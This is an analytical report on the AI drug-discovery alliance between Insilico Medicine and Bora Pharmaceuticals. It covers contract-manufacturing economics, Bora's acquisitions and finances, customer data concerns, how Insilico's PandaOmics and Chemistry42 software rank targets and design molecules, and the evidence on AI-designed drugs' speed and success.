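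Zhavoronkov seems to agree that deal totals are a weak measure of success. He told investors that the "ultimate measure" of Insilico's productivity is the drug candidates it delivers, rather than big deals, collaborations or publicity.

### How investors reacted

Insilico's shares have risen sharply on news of earlier deals. They climbed as much as 15% when the market opened on March 30, the day after the Lilly announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026). That deal included $115 million upfront, so investors had a definite payment to react to.

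Insilico's shares have also risen on much smaller announcements. On March 5, Insilico announced a memorandum of understanding with the drug regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and its shares closed up 8.6% at HK$56.10, according to Finet (2026). Finet credited the announcement with much of the rise, though the shares had been falling for some time and may have been due for a rebound. The closing price was more than double the HK$24.05 at which Insilico first sold the shares in December 2025. Investors who had paid that much for Insilico's prospects may have been inclined to treat any new partnership as good news.

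The Bora announcement seems to have caused less excitement. Insilico published it an hour before trading opened in Taipei and an hour and a half before it opened in Hong Kong, so investors in both companies could respond the same day. But neither Silver nor Fierce Pharma mentions a move in either company's shares.

Even a clear move in either company's share price would be hard to attribute to the alliance. Taiwan's main share index rose about 2% on July 15, according to CNA, so only a larger rise in Bora's shares would have suggested a reaction. Insilico's shares could have moved on other news. It had announced its deal with China Medical System two days earlier, two of its non-executive directors resigned on July 15, and by July 16 the press was reporting its forecast of a profit for the first half of the year. A first profit probably mattered more to most shareholders than an alliance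 without terms.

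## Why would a contract manufacturer want to discover drugs?

Bora probably wants to discover drugs because the owner of a successful drug earns far more from it than the company that manufactures it. Competition has also hurt sales of Bora's generic medicines, and patents would protect a new drug from competitors for some years. But discovery is a very different business from contract manufacturing, and Bora spends only about 3.5% of its revenue on all research and development.

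### How a CDMO earns money

A CDMO charges for its work whether or not the drug succeeds, and while a drug is in trials, the CDMO sells that work as projects. In July 2026, for example, Onconic Therapeutics hired Bora to make tablets at its Maple Grove plant for a phase 3 trial of the acid reflux drug JAQBO, according to *Bora Pharmaceuticals and Onconic Therapeutics Sign Manufacturing Agreement for JAQBO U.S. Clinical Development* (2026). The plant will also test the tablets' quality and stability and write the CMC documents. If the trial fails, Bora keeps its fees and loses only the chance of later orders.

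The larger sums come once a drug is on sale. The customer then orders batches year after year, partly because moving to another plant means repeating technology transfer. GSK recently renewed its contract with Bora through 2030, according to PharmaSource's *Bora Pharmaceuticals Extends Collaboration with GSK Through 2030*. Bora makes more than 20 GSK product lines at a plant in Mississauga, Canada, which it bought from GSK in 2020. PharmaCompass' *CDMO Bora inks $250M manufacturing deal with GSK* (2026) gives the value of the renewal as $250 million. This is a tenth of the headline value of the Insilico alliance, but for products that GSK already sells. Other CDMOs also depend on approved drugs, which brought in over 90% of revenue at the Swiss company Siegfried in 2025, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Siegfried delivers strong 2025 performance*.

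A contract manufacturer's profit depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a plant's capacity that is in use. The company pays for staff, filtered air and maintenance even when a plant is half empty, so an extra batch adds little cost. Bora's revenue rose 47% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and its gross margin rose from 36.0% to 41.3%. Bora credited busier plants for part of this, along with stronger sales of its own medicines.

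The fee for each dose is small. Bora's plants made 2.5 billion doses in 2025 and earned NT$10.64 billion, including their work for Bora itself, according to Bora Pharmaceuticals' annual results. That is about 14 US cents a dose. (The average mixes cheap tablets with expensive injections and includes development fees, so it is only a rough guide.)

Suppose the hypothetical arthritis tablet reaches the market and 100,000 people take it every day. At 14 cents a tablet, the manufacturer would earn about $5 million a year. If the drug's owner charged $10,000 a year per patient, it would take in $1 billion, about 200 times as much.

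The owner also has to pay for the failures. At the 4.5% chance of approval in the previous section's invented deal, a company would need to start about 22 programmes, on average, to get one approved drug. It would pay for laboratory work on all of them and trials on many, while a CDMO could earn fees from several of the failures. Owning drugs therefore suits companies that can afford many attempts, and a company that can afford only two or three will most likely get no approved drug.

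### Buying plants, from the finished tablet backwards

Bora has grown mostly by buying plants, and has sometimes gained the seller as a customer. In 2018 it bought the Taiwanese subsidiary of Impax Laboratories, an American drug company, for $18.5 million and agreed to supply Impax with generics, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2018), Impax's law firm. It made a similar deal for GSK's Canadian plant in 2020. In 2022 it bought TWi Pharmaceuticals, which had two plants, and the contract business of Eden Biologics, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bora's expansion tear continues as CDMO takes up stake in Tanvex*.

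Its main manufacturing deals since then have been larger:

| Date | Deal | Price | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Upsher-Smith, an American generics company | $210 million | Two plants in Minnesota, 48 generics and a US distribution network |
| August 2024 | Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Camden, Baltimore | About $30 million | Sterile filling of vials and syringes, freeze-drying |
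| January 2025 | 30.5% of Tanvex BioPharma | Shares in Bora's own biologics business | A commercial-scale biologics plant in San Diego |
| December 2025 | Alliance with Corealis Pharma | Not disclosed | Early formulation and trial batches of oral drugs |
| July 2026 | MacroGenics' manufacturing operations | $122.5 million | Late-stage and commercial biologics in Rockville, Maryland |

The purchase dates are completion dates. Press reports often give earlier dates because Bora announced the Upsher-Smith deal in January 2024 and the Baltimore deal that June. Upsher-Smith (2024) dated its sale to April 1, and Whooley (2024), in *Bora Pharmaceuticals completes buy of Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore manufacturing plant*, reported the Baltimore completion in late August. The Rockville price could rise by $5 million, depending on future customer orders.

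Tanvex formally acquired Bora's biologics subsidiary and paid for it with new Tanvex shares, according to Lottering (2024) in *Bora Pharmaceuticals Acquires 30.5% Stake in Tanvex Biopharma*. But the deal made Bora the largest shareholder in Tanvex, and Sheng became Tanvex's chairman.

These deals gave Bora more ways to make drugs that others had discovered. Of the deals, the alliance with Corealis, a private Canadian CDMO, covered the earliest work on oral drugs. Corealis develops early formulations and makes batches for the first trials, and Bora takes over for phase 3 and commercial supply. Corealis, like Bora, starts with a customer's molecule, although according to VBData's *Bora Pharmaceuticals and Corealis Pharma Forge Strategic Alliance* (2025), the partners advertised a service "from discovery to commercial launch". Pharma Manufacturing later reported a similar alliance between Corealis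 and another manufacturer, Rottendorf.

Insilico would supply the missing discovery step, but the alliance would be a strange way to fill Bora's plants. The only site where Bora has reported weak demand for new capacity is San Diego, which makes biologics, and Insilico mostly designs pills. Commercial production would also start late, in about 2038 if the alliance chose a candidate in January 2028 and trials took the median ten years. Bora's existing contracts should be bringing in commercial revenue long before then.

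Owning part of a drug would at least give Bora a say in where it is made, and a much better claim to the manufacturing work. When Insilico licenses a candidate to a company like Eli Lilly, the licensee normally chooses the manufacturer, and a large drug company may use its own plants.

### Sheng's aims and Bora's accounts

Sheng's two aims for the alliance are to lead the industry in AI-integrated contract services and to own new drugs. The first would be much cheaper to pursue. Bora already has most of the software and staff it would need to improve its plants, but it would have to spend money on new drugs for years before it could sell any.

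The wish for new drugs seems to be real, and it is older than the alliance. Sales of Bora's own medicines fell 11.3% in 2025, excluding products it had dropped. A new competitor hit one of its leading generics in November, and competition also increased for its version of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. In March 2026 Bora Pharmaceuticals told investors that it was refilling its pipeline with "differentiated assets, particularly NCEs in rare diseases". (NCEs are new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient no regulator has approved before.)

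Bora's most important rare-disease product is vigabatrin, which treats infantile spasms, a severe form of epilepsy. This helps explain the reported first focus on neurological disease. Bora's American sales staff already deal with doctors who treat epilepsy and could perhaps sell them another drug, but they couldn't do much with a new cancer drug.

Bora's research budget is much less convincing. The company spent NT$672 million, or about $21 million, on research and development in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Bora Pharmaceuticals Co., Ltd. (TPE:6472)* (2026), which uses data from S&P. Insilico spent more than twice that in six months. Much of Bora's budget presumably goes on new generics, which need no discovery. For the same year, Bora's board proposed a dividend of NT$10 a share, or about NT$1.25 billion, nearly twice the research budget.

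If Bora's early payment followed the proportions of Insilico's deal with SK Biopharmaceuticals, it would be $18 million and would therefore use up most of a year's research spending. If it followed the proportions of the Takeda deal, it would be $250 million, more than double the roughly $114 million of free cash that Bora generated in 2025.

Bora's acquisitions have also made it larger but not more profitable. Its revenue grew 34% between 2023 and 2025, while its operating income fell 37%, from NT$5,249 million to NT$3,294 million. Bora prefers to cite EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which by its own calculation rose 12.5% over the same period. S&P's figures show EBITDA falling, so the two must define it differently.

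Interest cost Bora another NT$485 million in 2025. According to Barchart, the company had about $433 million of debt, apparently at the end of March 2026, since Barchart's balance sheet matches the total assets Bora reported for that date. At the end of June, Bora held a record NT$8.4 billion (about $260 million) in cash, but it was saving this for the Rockville purchase, which closed two days later. In November, Bora was still telling investors that "elevated financing costs" were weighing on profit.

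Bora's profit can also nearly disappear. In the first quarter of 2026 it earned NT$407 million in operating income, but net income attributable to its shareholders was only NT$26 million, less than US$1 million, according to Washinmura's *Announcement of the Board's approval of the Q1 2026 consolidated financial report* (2026). Results recovered strongly in the next two quarters, but a company with quarters like that would still find it hard to fund a phase 3 trial alone.

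Bora could still start small. It could pay for two or three discovery programmes and sell or license the candidates before the expensive trials begin, as Insilico usually does. It could also bring in outside money, perhaps through the reported investment platform. But it can't plausibly develop a whole portfolio of new drugs to approval with its current finances.

Bora's later statements suggest that the cheaper aim has come first. In its August results, Bora reported that it had "signed a partnership" with Insilico, which makes it more likely that a framework document exists, but it gave no terms. It expected the partnership to improve its understanding of AI drug discovery and help it build customised manufacturing platforms for AI-designed small molecules. The results didn't mention proprietary assets or the $2.5 billion.

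They gave more space to BORA AIM, Bora's own programme for using AI in engineering, quality and production. Bora planned to spend the first six months testing early versions of its software agents, and to have AI-based services to show customers within a year. Neither its November results nor the Chinese text in 蕃新聞's *保瑞公佈2026年第三季財務報告* (2026) mentions Insilico or BORA AIM. Sheng wrote there that the focus was now on "execution", meaning finishing technology transfers on time and getting new filling lines ready.

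### Would customers object?

A customer has to tell its CDMO the recipe, the test methods, what went wrong in earlier batches, and how much it expects to sell and when. All of this would be useful to a CDMO that was developing a rival drug. The CDMO might also put its own product first when two drugs need the same filling line. A customer that worries about this can take its next drug elsewhere without having to prove any misuse.

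The best-known recent case is Catalent, one of the world's largest CDMOs. Novo Holdings, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, agreed in February 2024 to buy Catalent for $16.5 billion and to pass three of its plants on to Novo Nordisk, which needed them for its obesity and diabetes drugs. Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk's main competitor in those drugs, was a Catalent customer. Its chief executive publicly questioned the deal, but the purchase closed that December.

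Lilly had more reason to worry about the sale of Catalent than Bora's customers have to worry now. Novo Nordisk already had best-selling drugs and urgently wanted the capacity, while Bora and Insilico haven't named a drug target. But Catalent's new owner was a holding company, and Novo Nordisk took only three plants. Bora would itself own drugs that compete with those it makes for customers.

Samsung Biologics, a large Korean CDMO, announced plans in May 2025 to spin off Samsung Bioepis, which develops biosimilars (close copies of biologics), to separate that business clearly from its contract work, BioWorld reported. Bora, by contrast, has kept both kinds of business together. For example, Tanvex sells contract services under the name Bora Biologics and its own biosimilars under the name Tanvex.

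Bora's customers have tolerated some conflict of interest for years. Bora's subsidiary TWi is seeking approval for a generic version of Mavenclad, a multiple sclerosis drug, so Bora already competes with the kind of company it wants as a customer. The 20 largest drug companies still account for about 30% of its contract revenue. But a new drug could create a more serious conflict than a generic, because it could compete with a customer's drug while both are in trials, when confidential information is most valuable. A generic enters the market when the original's patents expire or fail in court, and its maker can learn much of what it needs from public documents.

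It is too early to tell whether the alliance has deterred any of Bora's customers. Bora won a record $437 million of contracts in the first nine months of 2026, but it had already reported $378 million of wins with its second-quarter results, so at most about $59 million can date from after June. That small figure isn't evidence of a boycott, since a single long contract can dominate a quarter.

CDMOs have standard ways to deal with these worries. The contract usually limits the use of confidential information to the customer's product, and gives the customer any process improvements specific to that product. The CDMO can keep its own drug projects in a separate team without access to customers' files. Customers can inspect the plant and its records, reserve capacity in advance, and require help moving production elsewhere if they leave. These measures work reasonably well for people and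 documents, although a customer may struggle to find out if someone has broken the rules.

AI makes customers' data harder to protect. If Bora trained a model on one customer's batch records, the model might improve a competitor's process without anyone at Bora opening the original records. Removing the data when the contract ended would be difficult, because a trained model doesn't store it as separate records. Customers would also want to know whether the model stays at Bora or goes to Insilico, which works for many of their competitors.

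Some customers might still let Bora pool their data. They pay a CDMO partly for its experience with other companies' drugs, and Bora's engineers already apply lessons from one product to the next. Bora could offer a discount to customers who agree, or train a separate model for each customer who refuses.

Bora also has data it can use without anyone's permission. About 30% of the work its plants did in 2025, by value, was on its own medicines. The dual engine that creates the conflict therefore also lets Bora start on AI without using customers' secrets. However, these medicines are mostly established generics, so their data may do little to help a model with the problems of a brand-new molecule.

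### What Insilico would get

Insilico has more to gain from Bora's factories than from its research budget. If rentosertib succeeds in phase 3, someone will have to make it in commercial quantities. Chung describes the alliance as one of Insilico's first public alliances with a global CDMO. Insilico could hire a manufacturer without an alliance, as it does now, but its chemists might learn from closer contact with Bora's formulators which molecules cause problems later.

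The location of Bora's plants may also matter. Bora advertises its American sites to customers who want supplies made in the United States. When it invested in Tanvex, Sheng cited the BIOSECURE Act, a US measure against relying on certain Chinese biotechnology companies. Insilico is listed in Hong Kong and runs its most advanced trial in China, so offering a drug made in Minnesota could make some American partners more comfortable.

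Insilico would find process data harder to buy elsewhere, and Bora can at least provide records from its own products. If these led to working manufacturing software, Insilico could sell it to other manufacturers, unless Bora negotiated exclusive rights.

If Bora paid $1 million a year for software and training, the contract would add nearly a fifth to Insilico's software revenue but almost nothing to its total revenue. This may limit how much attention Bora gets. Insilico's staff also have to deliver molecules to Lilly, SK, Takeda and others, some of which have already paid.

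When the SK deal was announced in June, Zhavoronkov told Fortune (2026) that Korean companies were "a bit more adventurous" and would accept more risk in return for very novel drugs, and that money from the AI boom was flowing into the country's drug industry. He may hope for the same in Taiwan, whose economy has also profited from AI chips. TaiGen Biotechnology, an earlier partner, is also based in Taipei, but it develops drugs, whereas Bora can manufacture them.

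## How does Insilico's software choose a target and design a molecule?

Any new drug from the alliance would probably start in Pharma.AI, Insilico's software. One of its tools, PandaOmics, ranks proteins by how promising they look as targets for a disease. Another, Chemistry42, proposes molecules that might act on the chosen protein. People still decide where to search, which molecules to make and which faults to fix.

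Insilico staff wrote most of the technical papers about these tools, so the papers are good evidence of how the tools work but weaker evidence of how well they perform.

### Ranking targets

PandaOmics, part of Pharma.AI's Biology42, starts with biological data from patients. To find a target for the hypothetical arthritis tablet, a user might load measurements of gene activity in joint tissue from people with and without arthritis. A gene that is much more active in the diseased joints may help cause the disease. But its activity may also be a result of the disease, or come from a type of cell that gathers in any inflamed joint, so gene activity alone is a poor guide.

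PandaOmics therefore adds other evidence, including genetic studies, maps of how proteins interact, and text. Insilico Medicine says on its website that the system includes 47 million publications, 5.5 million patents, 3.2 million research grants, nearly a million clinical trial records and 1.3 million biological samples labelled by disease.

Separate models then score each gene. *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation*, a study that used PandaOmics to look for targets in a cancer of the nose and throat, describes 23 of these models. Each gives a gene a score from 0 to 1, and all 23 count equally towards the ranking. One model, roughly speaking, follows random paths through a network that links genes, diseases and other things, and gives higher scores to genes that the paths often reach. Another works a bit like a film recommendation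 system, using known links between genes and diseases to predict missing ones. Others measure how much researchers have written about a gene, or how much money has gone into studying it.

Insilico checks the models with what it calls a "time machine" test. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trains them on data published before a certain date and sees whether they pick out the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. The test is sensible, but it measures how well the models predict the industry's interest, and most targets that interest the industry still fail. Such predictions are useful to a company that sells drug candidates to the industry, but the test is a much weaker measure of whether a target will work in patients.

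### Novelty and confidence

A well-studied target is safer because much is already known about it, but competitors may be years ahead with a drug. A novel target has fewer competitors but is much more likely to be the wrong choice.

The scoring involves the same trade-off. The real system has many more scores, but suppose, with invented numbers, that one arthritis protein scores 0.9 on gene activity and 0.2 on published evidence, while another scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.55 and 0.70, so the second, better-studied protein ranks higher. A user who wants something new can leave out the text scores or filter out well-studied proteins, which puts the first protein on top. Other filters remove proteins that a small molecule is unlikely to reach or that are active in the wrong tissues.

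According to *High-confidence cancer patient stratification through multiomics investigation of DNA repair disorders*, another study that used PandaOmics, there is no single correct way to identify a target or to balance novelty against confidence.

In practice, Insilico mostly favors confidence in a target over novelty. Zhavoronkov told investors on the August call that 6 of its 33 preclinical candidates act on targets nobody else is pursuing for the same disease. The other 27 aim to be better drugs for targets others are already working on. He said many drug companies like novelty only once a phase 2 trial has shown that the drug works, so a drug with a novel target is hard to sell early.

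Novel targets also take longer to check. After PandaOmics suggested "Target Z", a possible target for pain, Insilico Medicine spent eight months validating it. Its scientists bred mice without the gene, found the mice were less sensitive to pain, and tested an early compound in animals before optimising the drug. Insilico could skip most of this work for a target that rivals have already tested in patients.

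### Proposing and scoring molecules

Once a team has a target, it needs a molecule that binds to that target. There are far too many possible drug-like molecules to make or even list, so Chemistry42 generates a few thousand that look promising.

If the protein's shape is known, the user first uploads it and picks the pocket where the drug should bind. Otherwise, the user can start from a molecule that already binds to the protein. The user also sets acceptable ranges for properties such as size and decides how much each score should count.

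More than 40 generative models in *Chemistry42* then propose molecules in parallel, according to Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues (2023). Some write a molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model writes a sentence, and others build it as a network of atoms or in three dimensions. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to turn each known molecule into a set of coordinates and back. Decoding a new point between known molecules gives a new structure. Another type pairs a generator with a second network trained to distinguish generated molecules from real ones. The 2026 review *Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry* notes that this type is unstable to train and can get stuck producing the same few structures. Running many different models is a reasonable defence against such weaknesses.

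Chemistry42 scores the molecules as they appear:

| Question | How Chemistry42 estimates the answer |
|---|---|
| Will it bind? | Fits the molecule into the pocket and scores the contacts, using a model trained on measured binding strengths |
| Can a chemist make it? | Breaks the structure into pieces and compares them with about 200,000 common building blocks |
| Is it toxic or unstable? | Applies more than 460 rules that reject troublesome chemical groups |
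| Will the body absorb it? | Checks size, fat-solubility and similar properties; users can add their own prediction models |
| Is it new? | Compares it with known molecules |

The scores go back to the generative models, which adjust to produce more molecules like the high-scoring ones. This trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. Ivanenkov and colleagues found that the results usually stop improving after about 72 hours. From a first run, a user with moderate skill can expect one to five new molecules worth making, and an expert can expect 10 to 20.

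All of these scores are estimates, and a generator that searches long enough will find molecules that score well only because an estimate is wrong, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this, but chemists still have to make a molecule and test it to be sure that it binds.

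Insilico's work on CDK20, a possible target in liver cancer, shows how the measurements feed into the next round. Nobody had determined the protein's structure by experiment, so the team used a prediction from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure software. Chemistry42 designed 8,918 molecules. After further computer modelling and inspection by eye, the team shortlisted 54 and chose seven to make. One of them bound to CDK20, weakly, with a dissociation constant of 8.9 micromolar. (This is the concentration at which half of the protein has the molecule attached, so lower is better.)

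The chemists then used the laboratory result to decide which part of that molecule to keep, and told Chemistry42 to keep the central ring structure and vary the rest. They chose six molecules from the second round, and the best reached 0.21 micromolar, about 42 times stronger. Insilico also uses its results to retrain its models, but one project's few dozen measurements can't improve a model very much.

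### From TNIK to rentosertib

Insilico's best-documented project is rentosertib, its drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). To find a target, Ren and colleagues gave PandaOmics 15 public sets of gene activity data on IPF, 11 from lung tissue and four from blood.

They then limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off and that chemists know how to block. Humans have about 500 kinases among roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so this limit removed more than 97% of the possible targets. The team also filtered for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could reach. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates. Ren and colleagues call the search unbiased, which fairly describes how PandaOmics ranked the remaining kinases.

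TNIK was a new target for IPF, but other scientists had already linked it to scarring. Ren and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which a compound that blocks TNIK weakened the effect on lung cancer cells of TGF-β, a protein that drives scarring. PandaOmics seems to have combined findings that were already published. That is useful, since nobody had acted on them, though it is more modest than discovering new biology.

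The published ranking may also not be the one that started the project. Insilico chose rentosertib as its preclinical candidate in February 2021, 18 months after Pharma.AI first identified TNIK as the target, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug*. TNIK was therefore chosen in about August 2019, but one of the 15 datasets, GSE150910, appears to date from 2020, so the ranking in the paper is probably a later rerun. Insilico's account of the choice has also changed slightly. Insilico described the search as "aging-informed" when it announced the phase 3 trial, but in the 2024 paper the link between TNIK and ageing is supporting evidence from a separate analysis.

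The team had crystal structures of TNIK to design from, which it had lacked for CDK20. It chose the pocket where TNIK normally holds ATP, the molecule that supplies kinases with phosphate, because many successful drugs block kinases there. But all kinases have a similar pocket, so a drug that fits one may fit dozens. The team therefore told Chemistry42 to look for molecules that would form a hydrogen bond with a particular point at the edge of the pocket and push a water-repelling group into a cavity at the back, which varies more from one kinase to the next.

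The software ran about 30 generative models and shared scores between them. The team picked molecules that looked new and easy to make, and had them synthesised and tested. Some bound TNIK very strongly, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that the body uses to clear other drugs, and they barely dissolved in water. The software solved binding before it solved absorption, and the same faults would later cause problems for a company trying to turn the molecule into a tablet.

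The next rounds aimed to fix these faults and led to rentosertib, then known as INS018_055. In tests against 430 kinases and follow-up measurements on 42 of them, it inhibited TNIK most strongly, halving its activity at 31 nanomolar. But it also inhibited several others at less than 1 micromolar, including TGFBR1, the receptor through which TGF-β acts.

If rentosertib works in patients, some of the benefit may come from blocking these other kinases, so success would be stronger evidence that the AI designed a good molecule than that it chose the right target in TNIK. Ren and colleagues do have separate evidence for TNIK. Genetically lowering its level in lung cells, without the drug, also reduced the response to TGF-β that leads to scarring.

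The chemistry took less than a year of the 18 months. Contractors did much of the laboratory work, including the animal studies, and the Chinese company WuXi AppTec supplied the compound. For another drug, the obesity treatment ISM0676, Insilico Medicine made and tested fewer than 200 molecules and went from project start to preclinical candidate in 14 months.

### MMAI Gym and outside assistants

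The tools described so far are specialist software with their own screens and menus, but in the past year Insilico's platform team has spent most of its effort adapting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to drug discovery. It does this in MMAI Gym, a system for training and testing both Insilico's models and other people's.

A model trained in MMAI Gym first learns from worked examples in chemistry and biology. It then attempts problems and receives a score for each attempt, as the generative models in Chemistry42 do. One kind of problem is retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist can buy. Finally, the model is tested on a set of standard benchmarks.

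Insilico and the American company Liquid AI trained a model this way that is tiny by current standards, with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Insilico says it matches or comes close to the best results in retrosynthesis, and that it performs up to ten times better on some chemistry tasks than it did before the training. The second comparison is not very demanding, since the original model was not specialized in chemistry. A drug company can run a model this small on its own computers, without sending secret molecules to anyone else. A larger model, with 24 billion parameters, improved on 78 drug design tasks and matched or beat several specialist programs.

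Insilico says it can now test models on more than 1,000 drug discovery tasks. One of them is predicting a protein's structure, the task that made AlphaFold famous. Insilico's management estimates that this task is 1% to 2% of the work of discovering a small-molecule drug, a useful reminder that even a very good model can't discover drugs by itself. But the count of 1,000 doesn't mean much on its own, because some tasks matter far more than others.

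Insilico also has a conflict of interest in testing models. It writes the tests, sells training that helps models pass them, enters its own models, and since July 2026 has sold testing as a service. Management argues that only a company that has developed several drug candidates knows which skills matter, which is probably true. A drug company choosing between models would still want results from tests that none of the sellers wrote.

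In 2026 Insilico also began letting scientists use its tools through outside AI assistants. The tools now support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an AI model call other software. In the second quarter Insilico launched Chemistry42+, which works through programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A chemist can ask in plain English for pairs of similar molecules with very different activity, and the assistant runs the calculations and returns the pairs. PandaClaw does a similar job for biological data.

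This should make the tools much easier for newcomers to use, perhaps including Bora's staff. It also makes Insilico easier to replace, because an assistant that can call Chemistry42 can call a competitor's software just as easily.

### Competition from general AI models

On the August call, Insilico's management said that general models from frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to be "comparable to us", though not quite at its level, in target discovery and some other kinds of biology. It said they already did better on some tasks, such as those based on the public database Open Targets, but not on Insilico's own benchmarks. It added that Insilico was "a little biased".

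The admission is believable because it goes against Insilico's interest, and because choosing a target depends heavily on reading papers and analysing public data, which general models do well. PandaOmics will be worth less if any subscriber to a good assistant can combine 47 million publications with gene activity data, which few people could do before.

Management was far more confident about chemistry, which it called "the real moat". It counts 700 or more prediction tasks in chemistry and said that many general models "do not come even close" on them. It said that a very simple formula with three or four inputs sometimes beats everything else, and that Insilico knows which formula to use because it has tried it in many experiments. Management doesn't expect the frontier laboratories to catch up for at least a year and a half, partly because they lack Insilico's access to Chinese laboratories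 that can test molecules quickly.

Some outside research supports this. *Large language models open new way of AI-assisted molecule design for chemists* (2025) describes ChatChemTS, a chatbot that operates a molecule generator for chemists. It handled all the main steps, from writing the scoring function to analysing the results. But when the researchers asked for a molecule to block EGFR, a kinase involved in cancer, the design lacked the main structures that common kinase drugs use to bind to the edge of the pocket. Insilico's chemists had explicitly asked for this binding when they designed rentosertib. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though, because language models have improved greatly since the study and the missing requirement is easy to add.

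Other evidence suggests that the generator itself gives Insilico little protection. AstraZeneca uses a comparable generator, REINVENT, in most of its drug discovery programmes, according to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* (2026), and anyone can download the current version. A general-purpose AI model doesn't need to be good at chemistry itself if it can run REINVENT, read the results and order the best molecules from a contract laboratory.

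Neither study compares a current frontier model with Chemistry42 on the same problem. Until someone publishes that comparison, which would settle the matter, the claim about chemistry rests mainly on Insilico's own statements and the candidates it has produced. Insilico's store of measurements, including those on failed molecules that nobody publishes, and its chemists' experience are probably the hardest things to copy. Even that advantage may not last, because if training in MMAI Gym can make a tiny model competitive in retrosynthesis, a frontier laboratory with similar data could presumably do the same with a much larger one.

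### Designing drugs for the brain

If Bora and Insilico do begin with neurological disease, as CNA reported, both steps get harder.

Good data on the target are scarcer, because doctors rarely remove brain tissue from living patients. Samples usually come from people who have died, so they show the end of a disease better than its cause. *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* (Pun and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It combined 12 comparisons of gene activity in central nervous system tissue with data from motor neurons grown from stem cells. Lab-grown neurons are available in quantity, but they are young cells without a brain around them, so a target that looks good in both sources is more convincing than one found in a single source.

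The molecule then has to cross the blood-brain barrier. The cells that line blood vessels in the brain fit together so tightly that most drugs can't slip between them, and pumps in these cells push many of the rest back into the blood. Molecules that get through are usually small and fairly soluble in fat, with few of the chemical groups that form hydrogen bonds with water. Chemistry42 lets chemists set limits on these properties and tighten them for a brain drug.

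Tighter limits leave fewer molecules to choose from, and the requirements conflict. Hydrogen bonds often help a drug bind to its target, so removing them can make the drug weaker. Making a molecule more soluble in fat tends to make it less soluble in water, and therefore harder to turn into a good tablet. A more fat-soluble molecule may also bind to more unintended proteins. Bora's formulators would therefore have good reason to get involved early in a brain programme.

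Insilico has designed two drugs against the same target, NLRP3, a protein that sets off inflammation. ISM8969 enters the brain and is meant for diseases such as Parkinson's. ISM5059 is meant for inflammation elsewhere in the body and stays out of the brain, which avoids side effects there. Insilico says ISM9528, its pain drug for Target Z, can also enter the brain.

Most of the evidence that these molecules go where they should comes from animals, whose barriers and pumps differ somewhat from ours. ISM8969 is the furthest along of the three, and volunteers in Australia took the first doses in June 2026. Blood samples will show how well their bodies absorb it, but not how much reaches the brain. To measure that, researchers usually have to test the fluid around the spinal cord or scan the brain with a radioactive tracer.

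## Do AI-designed drugs arrive faster or work better?

AI seems to help companies reach a preclinical candidate sooner, and AI-designed drugs have passed phase 1 trials more often than other drugs. But there is no good evidence that they do better in phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, and none had won FDA approval by October 2026. Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, did well in a small phase 2a trial. Results from the larger trial that should show whether it works are not due until about 2029.

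A company can be ahead on speed, success in trials or the quality of its medicines without being ahead on the others. Its software might halve the time it takes to find drugs, but those drugs might fail just as often. The software might also find drugs that reliably pass their trials but are no better than those patients already take.

### Insilico's speed record

In the Bora announcement, Insilico Medicine said it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. It also said regulators had cleared 13 of its candidates for human trials, and the number was still 13 in August.

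The most detailed public record covers 22 Insilico drug candidates from 2021 to 2024. Insilico took about 13 months on average to choose each candidate and made about 70 molecules in the process, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*. The fastest project, a cancer drug it was developing with Fosun Pharma, took nine months.

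It is fairly clear when the clock stops. Zhavoronkov said on the August call that by the time Insilico names a candidate, it has usually done 28-day animal studies in at least two species. (These are less formal than the safety studies regulators require.)

The start date is harder to determine. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) measures from "target discovery", while *AI Meets IPF*, an account of rentosertib by the company's researchers, measures from "project initiation". These dates may be nearly the same for a well-known target but can be far apart for a novel one. In August 2026, Insilico Medicine told investors it had known about Target Z, its possible pain target, for "quite a while" and had seen a striking result in an experiment almost two years earlier. It named the candidate in July 2026. This programme took well over 18 months, measured from the discovery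 of the target.

Rentosertib is probably the fairest test, because Insilico set out to time it. Zhavoronkov told TD Securities that the company wanted to see how long it would take to do "everything from scratch" with a novel target and a novel molecule. It took 18 months, at the slow end of Insilico's range but still well under 2.5 years. Fierce Biotech puts the cost at about $2 million.

The evidence that Insilico is faster than traditional methods is weaker than the evidence for its own record. Other companies are already pursuing the targets of 27 of the 33 candidates, so they had probably done much of the work of checking those targets, and may have published molecules to learn from. The Bora announcement doesn't give a source for the traditional figure of 2.5 to 4 years, or the number of those slower projects that had equally well-known targets. Some of the speed may also come from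 the Chinese laboratories that test Insilico's molecules. A fair comparison would need a team of chemists using traditional methods on the same kinds of targets, with the same laboratories. Insilico hasn't published such a comparison, so it is unsafe to assume that the team would take twice as long.

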